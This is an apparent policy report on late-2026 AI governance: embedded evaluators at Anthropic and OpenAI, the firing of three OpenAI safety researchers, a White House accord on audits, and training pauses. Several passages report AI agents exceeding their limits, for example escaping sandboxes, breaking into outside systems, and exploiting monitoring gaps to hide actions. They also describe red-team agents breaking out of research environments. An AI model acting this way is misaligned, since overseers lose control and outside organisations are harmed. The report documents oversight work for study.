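Trump called the fear of AI a hoax and said that "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Because both governments were hostile, the third step in Amodei's plan had no sponsor, and the second lacked the government support it needed.

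Sacks also argued that liability law already gives companies a reason to build AI that behaves, because they must pay for the harm it does. Two chief executives added that customers would abandon agents that misbehaved. Sinha replies in a column that OpenAI's customers had little reason to leave, because its agents attacked outsiders rather than customers. Sinha also argues that liability applies only after the damage is done, and that no insurer could cover a catastrophe on the scale the labs describe.

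Sinha had his own doubts about Amodei's plan for China. He drew on a model of a two-player race developed by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how much both lose if AI escapes control, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up.

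Amodei assumes that China would sprint, and wants to slow it with tighter controls on chips. But in the model, a laggard stops sprinting when it believes a catastrophe would hurt it more, not when it has fewer chips. Sinha therefore thought it odd that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. Amodei could reply that the controls are meant to give American labs a large enough lead to slow down for a year even if China never changed its mind, though that would only postpone the problem.

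A limit on speed would also be hard to verify. Amodei gave the example of the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a strong argument against relying on remote monitoring and a reason to have inspectors inside the building.

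Others accepted the danger but did not want the industry to police itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Sinha added that a bank examiner works for the regulator, whereas the labs invite their evaluators and write their contracts.

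The comparison with banking fails on both counts. Amodei had asked governments to require other labs to admit evaluators too, which would partly fix the comparison, but no government had agreed to do so by the time the first evaluators moved in. Until one does, an evaluator's main power is to publish. This could matter in California, where a company that misleads the public about whether it follows its safety framework can owe a penalty. A critical report by an evaluator inside the company would be useful evidence for the state's Attorney General.

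### What an evaluator may see and publish

Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have". He also said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

In private, however, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, The Indian Express). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

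Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it would keep the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

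The companies had some reason to fear leaks. METR, the non-profit that Amodei had named as a model evaluator, disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed METR's systems. METR believed they had not reached any sensitive information. But a strict rule against working at two labs would have a serious drawback, because outsiders who know several companies well are best placed to judge whether one is slowing down while another speeds up.

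More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations, with broad access for evaluators and protection from retaliation by the companies, according to the Ukrainian report *Контроль замість безпеки* from РБК-Україна.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

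Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may then publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the material. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

- At the lowest, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
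- At the middle tier, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- At the top, where METR is so far alone, they have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those of the middle tier.

In September Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. A month later that arrangement was still at an early stage, and Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

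The terms for METR are close to what Amodei promised. The most serious gap is that METR is barred from seeing the models' architecture, which can affect how easily people can monitor their reasoning. METR is also a single non-profit, with six people to check a very large company. Still, within five weeks Anthropic delivered most of what it had promised, and the published terms were better than those it had reportedly been seeking ten days earlier.

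### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, while it was negotiating with its own evaluators, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examine internal records for that investigation, and Korbak was METR's main technical contact.

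OpenAI said the three researchers it fired had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach going beyond what the researchers had described in public, but did not say what it was. The leaders said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for doing so.

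The researchers called the explanation a pretext. Korbak wrote that he was told orally, without details, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

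In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three said they had acted within the working norms of the time. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that they also said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, that they were not the source of a press report about OpenAI's less monitorable new designs, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise on evaluators and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to drop it.

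The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI may sincerely believe that the three shared too much with METR, and the three may believe just as sincerely that sharing it was their job. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared and what the rules were at the time, and OpenAI has published neither. The company may have legal reasons not to discuss individual employees. But it made a serious accusation in public, and the three replied with specific claims that it has not answered in detail.

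Whoever is right, the dismissals could make evaluation harder. Even with a badge and a laptop, an evaluator depends on employees to explain the records and point out where to look. Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working with METR may well tell evaluators less.

### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will carry out two assessments, on alignment and on monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training, mainly to help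 OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish results.

Apollo's terms are the clearest guide to the arrangement. The table sets them beside METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
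| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can publicly dispute | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

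Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' controls, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will list the questions it could not answer. It can also explain how redactions weaken its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said.

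thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's promise of employee-like access. That is correct. OpenAI gives each evaluator what it thinks the particular assessment needs, which is how outside audits usually work, whereas an employee can look around and follow up whatever seems odd. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under a White House accord signed in late September, and did not mention Altman's pledge. It has called them a first phase with longer-term embedding to follow, so the pledge is unmet rather than dropped.

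The rule about conversations is especially restrictive after the October dismissals. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem that does not appear in the records, OpenAI can keep it out of the report by declining to confirm it, and readers would learn only that something was missing.

In early December, thezvi judged that neither company had fully provided the employee-like access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect. The criticism applies much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic.

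### What outsiders have found so far

Neither programme appears to have published its first report yet, but METR's earlier work inside the labs suggests what to expect. In March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. The companies can act on these findings, which their own staff had missed.

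METR has also publicly disagreed with a lab. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and thought the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, and METR thought the survey was poor evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

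Critics nevertheless question METR's independence. Sacks has pointed out that it shares investors and staff with Anthropic. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill, though it would also lose access to that company's models. Its review in May is better evidence of its independence than its funding is.

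METR's most important findings concern the speed of research at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, it studied training data, unreleased models and interviews with staff. On Anthropic's own index of test results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated that the overall pace was about double that of March 2024 to October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

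METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about this figure. By that estimate, if progress had gone from one unit a year to two, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, because people answered with little thought and individual output is not the same as company output. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might exaggerate real improvement, and that the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

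METR's estimate included several newer models that had never been released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This made it higher than the figure of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in the documentation for a recent model. An outsider with only public information would have seen a smaller acceleration.

Most of the period that METR measured came before Amodei's essay, so the findings do not show that Anthropic ignored its chief executive's call to slow down. They do support his claim that AI was speeding up its own development. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who responded to the report, said that the investigation was separate from the embedded-evaluator programme and had begun well before it, according to ETV Bharat. He added that it illustrated why evaluators were a good idea.

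It also showed how much a company can hold back. Earlier in the year METR had run a pilot with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that, except where noted, the companies had not redacted anything else important to its conclusions. Anthropic's redactions in November were much heavier. The pilot examined whether AI agents might misbehave, while the November study examined how Anthropic makes progress so quickly, which is far more valuable information to a competitor. Yet rival labs would need to see the speed of one another's research before they could trust each other to slow down.

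## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, outside audits and board oversight, but did not promise to slow down.

The accord's title is confusing. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump prefers the term, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The accord therefore covers today's models. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI far smarter than people.

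### Government testing before the accord

The administration had already arranged to examine new models in two ways. In May 2026, companies agreed to give early access to their models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department. The center is the renamed US AI Safety Institute, with which OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements during Biden's presidency. It could test a model and warn the developer but had no legal power to block a release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists such partnerships among the existing "building blocks" of a national safety system.

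The second arrangement grew out of alarm about hacking. In April, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and the companies had pushed for 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The White House had called off a signing in May, reportedly after David Sacks phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow American companies down. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the final text ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing" of new models.

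Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed it too, but he wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that posed an unacceptable risk to national security.

Officials presented the detailed framework to the companies at the White House on 4 August, and the companies agreed to it. The administration kept the terms private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced some of them together from other reports and a person familiar with the briefing:

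- The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk, though officials had not clearly defined either condition. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.
- Companies submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review it.
- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it.
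- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be exempt. These include the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

The review could delay a release but would not stop training. A company that finished a model on 1 March could submit it for review, release it on 31 March and train its successor the whole time. The reported limit on employees' access might have slowed research more, because companies use their unreleased models to build the next ones. But companies can avoid the limit by not submitting a model.

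Critics disagreed about whether the framework was too weak or too strong, but many objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime" worked out behind closed doors. Representative Lori Trahan wanted to put a civilian agency in charge that the public could question. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what it contains. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has done what it agreed to do.

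### How the administration came to back audits

Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "hoax" on 14 September and used social media to criticise Amodei's call for a slowdown. Many of his officials also distrusted the organisations best able to check the labs. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators had been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about extinction from AI. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

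Within two weeks, however, Trump was endorsing outside audits. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the political pressure. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, including an Australian government website, and former employees of AI companies were warning of extinction. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and in a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump dined privately with Amodei on 27 September. Two days later he invited nearly two dozen technology executives to lunch, and six of them signed the accord.

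The accord let Trump respond to these fears without supporting regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and called the document "morally binding", although it has no legal force.

Eastland saw the accord as a shift towards safety, while lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently moved away from scrutiny. Both readings are reasonable. Trump was taking the risks more seriously than he had on 14 September. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord, under which companies hire someone else to check their safeguards, with the June order, under which the government would examine models itself.

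### The four layers

The main text fits on one page and bears the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
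2. **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The clause about hacking clearly responds to recent events. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet during tests and then got into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

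It is fair to hold the six companies to all four layers, because near the end of the accord they state that they are "committed to doing this" whether or not a law requires it. That is hard to read as anything but a promise. Some doubt remains about how firm it is because, as Eastland noted, the accord says companies "should" put the layers in place, which sounds like advice.

The accord has no thresholds for how dangerous a model may be, no duty to stop training or withhold a model, no requirement to publish what the auditors find, and no penalties. Adding these would make it a stronger safeguard.

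Suppose an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses half of its models' attempts to break into other systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which must make sure the company fixes the problem. But the committee has no deadline, and in the meantime the company can train and release models without telling the public about the problem. The company could take a year to fix it and still claim to have kept its promise. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

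### Compared with 2023 and with the calls to slow down

The table sets the accord beside the White House commitments of 2023 and the plan in Amodei's essay of 12 September.

| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Test major new models before release | Monitor models during training and deployment | Evaluators help to assess models and how companies train them |
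| Outside scrutiny | Independent experts help with testing | An auditor or evaluator checks the company's controls | Evaluators with employee-like access check its safety practices |
| Publication | Report each major model's abilities, limits and test results | None | Evaluators publish key findings without the company's editing |
| Work with other companies | Join a forum on standards and share information on dangers | Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Agree on standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
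| Theft of model weights | Limit access and watch for insiders | Not mentioned | Not one of the plan's three steps |
| Flaw rewards, labelling, social harms, public benefit | One commitment on each | Not mentioned | Not among the three steps |
| Board oversight | None | An independent committee | Not among the three steps |
| Future law | Commitments last until similar regulations take effect | It "may make sense to codify these steps" later | Governments require other labs to admit evaluators |

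The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in two ways. First, it extends to training, whereas a company could keep its 2023 promise on testing by examining a model just before release. This matters because the Hugging Face attack happened before the model involved had been released. Second, the accord provides for someone outside the company to check whether its safeguards work. Under the 2023 commitments, outsiders only helped look for dangers in the models.

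The most serious step backwards is that a company could carry out the whole accord without publishing anything. Wang and colleagues could score the 2023 commitments because companies had promised to report on their models, and even then the evidence was thin. State and European law still require some safety reporting, but neither the companies nor Trump added to it. The accord also has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to share information about dangers and attempts to get around safeguards, which the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* had singled out for praise. Regular meetings might still lead to such sharing.

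Fewer companies signed than in 2023. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments, but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting and did not sign. xAI's signature was a gain, because the company had neither made the 2023 commitments nor joined the Frontier Model Forum.

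Amodei got a weaker version of the first step in his plan and very little of the second. The accord has no limit on the rate of progress and no promise of employee-like access for evaluators. It also doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. They could cite the president's support for their meetings on safety standards, but the accord mentions only standards and best practices, not the pace of development.

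Amodei's essay probably influenced the audit requirement. Trump's officials had been suspicious of evaluators, but Trump endorsed them soon after Amodei made them the first step of a widely discussed plan and then met with him privately. But the 2023 pause letter and several state bills had already included outside audits, and the hacking incidents and coming elections would also have given Trump a reason to act. The accord contains nothing specific to a slowdown, and Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks was more satisfied, and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

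### Who could enforce it

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord partly because it may be easier to enforce than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that announced these promises and broke them. Cato's paper *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* also suggests that courts could come to treat the four layers as normal industry practice. A company without an outside auditor might then struggle to defend itself after an accident, even if it had not signed the accord.

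Both routes would work better for some promises than for others. A company that never hired an auditor would have little defence. A broken promise of "robust" controls would be much harder to prove, because neither the companies nor the government defined the word. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring a case. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made its chair in 2025, knows the accord's terms well because he is a vice-chair of the task force putting it into practice. But he would be enforcing a document that the president has praised as self-policing.

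The Cato Institute's doubts are mostly about the government. The accord does not specify which agency decides whether controls are good enough, whether a favourable audit protects a company from legal action, or what punishments are possible. The institute fears that these gaps give the administration too much freedom to punish companies it dislikes, and cites the administration's past disputes with Anthropic. Smaller companies also had no part in writing standards that may eventually apply to them.

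Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor sets a single method of testing. The Cato Institute considers this a strength because companies can choose an expert without waiting for the government to license one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors.

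The six companies are free to hire evaluators with little experience of frontier models. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's system during a hacking test. According to a report that Nolan summarises, the model reached the internet because of a setup error by Irregular, the outside security company involved in the test. Irregular is an experienced evaluator that OpenAI used to test Astra. If specialists can make this mistake, a less experienced firm could make worse ones.

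Money is another difficulty, because an auditor that depends on a lab for income has a reason not to upset that lab. METR avoids this problem by taking no payment for its evaluations, but donations may not support enough auditors like it for the whole industry. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A shared fund that all the labs paid into, with someone else assigning the auditors, would reduce the conflict of interest, but the accord does not provide for one.

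### The December deadlines

Companies agreed to carry out the 2023 commitments "immediately", according to the White House statement quoted in Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*. The 2026 accord originally had no dates. On 4 October Trump created an interagency task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force met the six companies on 3 December, and the White House published a timetable that evening. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now represents it.

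| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit ends and who sees it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The dates in the timeline |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
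| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises | Whether the meeting happens, since this is only an aim |

Stan (2026) reports the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and points out that the promises remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the controls should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and keep them from unexpectedly getting into other systems.

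The timetable makes the accord easier to check. By New Year anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The task force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February, just after the last deadline, so it could list the companies that delivered, though the White House has not promised this.

Some companies have little left to do by 31 December. OpenAI has had a Safety Advisory Group since 2023, and Anthropic has internal teams that assess risk. OpenAI has also come closest to naming its auditors, having presented its November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as part of its work under the accord. The agreements with METR and Apollo fit the third layer well because both cover OpenAI's ability to monitor its models. Goodfire's research is useful but is not an audit of the company's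 controls.

Anthropic already has METR working inside the company and has narrower arrangements with SecureBio and Faculty. METR's access to internal systems should let it check whether many of the controls work, so Anthropic could reasonably count it as the required evaluator.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX appear not to have named an auditor under the accord by early December. Google has used outside testers before, including Apollo, but testing a model for dangerous abilities is different from checking whether the company's safeguards work. The four companies had less than four weeks after the December meeting to find an auditor. Only a handful of small organisations specialise in this work, and two of them, METR and Apollo, already have large projects at other labs. A large accounting or cybersecurity firm could probably start sooner, but it might be better at confirming that a company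 follows its procedures than at judging whether those procedures would catch a deceptive model.

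## The training delays of late 2026

OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models when it signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, and it restarted two days later. The accord did not require a pause in training. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The same day, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limits for the whole industry.

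### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an AI agent that OpenAI was training to search for information got onto the live internet, although OpenAI had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent found a gap in the network restrictions that let it reach a public chatbot.

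OpenAI had considered the training run safe because it assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring caught it. The system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Qianlong's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI had extended this monitoring over the summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, and expected staff to pause any activity they could not clear within 30 minutes of a serious alarm.

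OpenAI permanently ended the affected run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, though ChatGPT and the service it sells to developers continued as normal. Before restarting, it required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to red-team the system further.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded. They used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up to move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many other companies use. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, tightened its network restrictions, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security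 concerns* reported. That count seems to start from the incident, so the wider halt was probably a little shorter.

OpenAI reported that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a modest standard, because a capable agent might still get online unnoticed by a harder method. OpenAI had also not said in advance what result would count as a pass.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have checked the repairs before training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a separate review earlier in the year. They had found, among other things, a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security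 overhaul* (2026).

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came at "a real competitive cost", but did not give a figure. Including the two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI had halted some of its most important training for about 25 days between July and the start of October.

OpenAI stopped work in both cases because its security had failed, and political pressure does not explain these halts well. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами* noted that OpenAI announced its first slowdown in August, a week after Senator Sanders had written to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to stop developing AI. But OpenAI had begun shutting down research jobs before the letter, immediately after the Hugging Face break-in in July. The September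 pause was an equally direct response to a security failure.

### What Anthropic delayed

Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, but Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred.

Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, to better protect the weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it useful.

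Anthropic has used some of the delay to move staff to security and safety projects. Dozens of specialists moved over the preceding months, and more than 100 others were on their way, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It has also set up tightly isolated computing environments to protect its model weights, and is replacing outside suppliers' software with its own where it can. Some of this work began before the delay. Qianlong reported in September that Anthropic was moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work in response to its models' break-ins.

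Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing in the meantime and would make up part of the lost time, though far from all of it. Such research can include testing training methods on small models so that the large run goes better. A six-week delay in pre-training will therefore probably delay the finished model by less than six weeks.

Anthropic announced a second measure that could matter more in the long run. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei called the rule an experiment and said the company might extend the period.

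The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement by setting a minimum length for each round. Amodei compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If AI became so good at research that every model could produce a better one in a week, a lab could go through 52 generations in a year. A 14-day wait would lengthen each round to three weeks and reduce that number to about 17, while a 90-day wait would reduce it to fewer than four.

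The effect is much smaller today, because building a new model still takes far longer than a week and the previous models can keep doing research during the wait. But the rule targets the right process, because METR had attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI.

### How the delays compare with the 2023 letter

The pause letter had called for a halt in training, and these delays are the clearest cases of leading labs stopping some of it. Otherwise, they have little in common with what the Future of Life Institute wanted.

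| | The 2023 letter | OpenAI's pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | At least six months | 11 days | At least six weeks |
| Who stops | All labs | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Pre-training of the next model |
| Condition for restarting | Six months pass, with shared safety protocols as the goal | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming | Anthropic is satisfied with security and alignment |
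| Outside verification | Public and verifiable, with outside audits of the protocols | None reported before the restart | None reported so far |

OpenAI's pause was broader in one respect than the one the letter called for. The letter would have let labs keep testing and using the models they had already trained, but OpenAI also stopped evaluating its best models and stopped letting them use tools. It had good reason to, because the Hugging Face break-in had happened during an evaluation.

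OpenAI also had the clearest conditions for restarting, because an engineer can check whether a particular gap is closed. Establishing that a future model's alignment is good enough is much harder, and Anthropic has not published a test for it. But Anthropic's delay leaves room for broader work, whereas OpenAI used its delay mostly to improve security.

The largest difference from the letter is that each company stopped alone. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that Google was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* likewise describes Meta as pressing ahead in August while OpenAI slowed down.

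Neither delay meets Anthropic's own standard for a workable pause. According to Scientific American, the company wrote in June that a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Amodei does not claim otherwise; he still rejects pausing and describes the delay as a step towards a slower pace.

### The models of November

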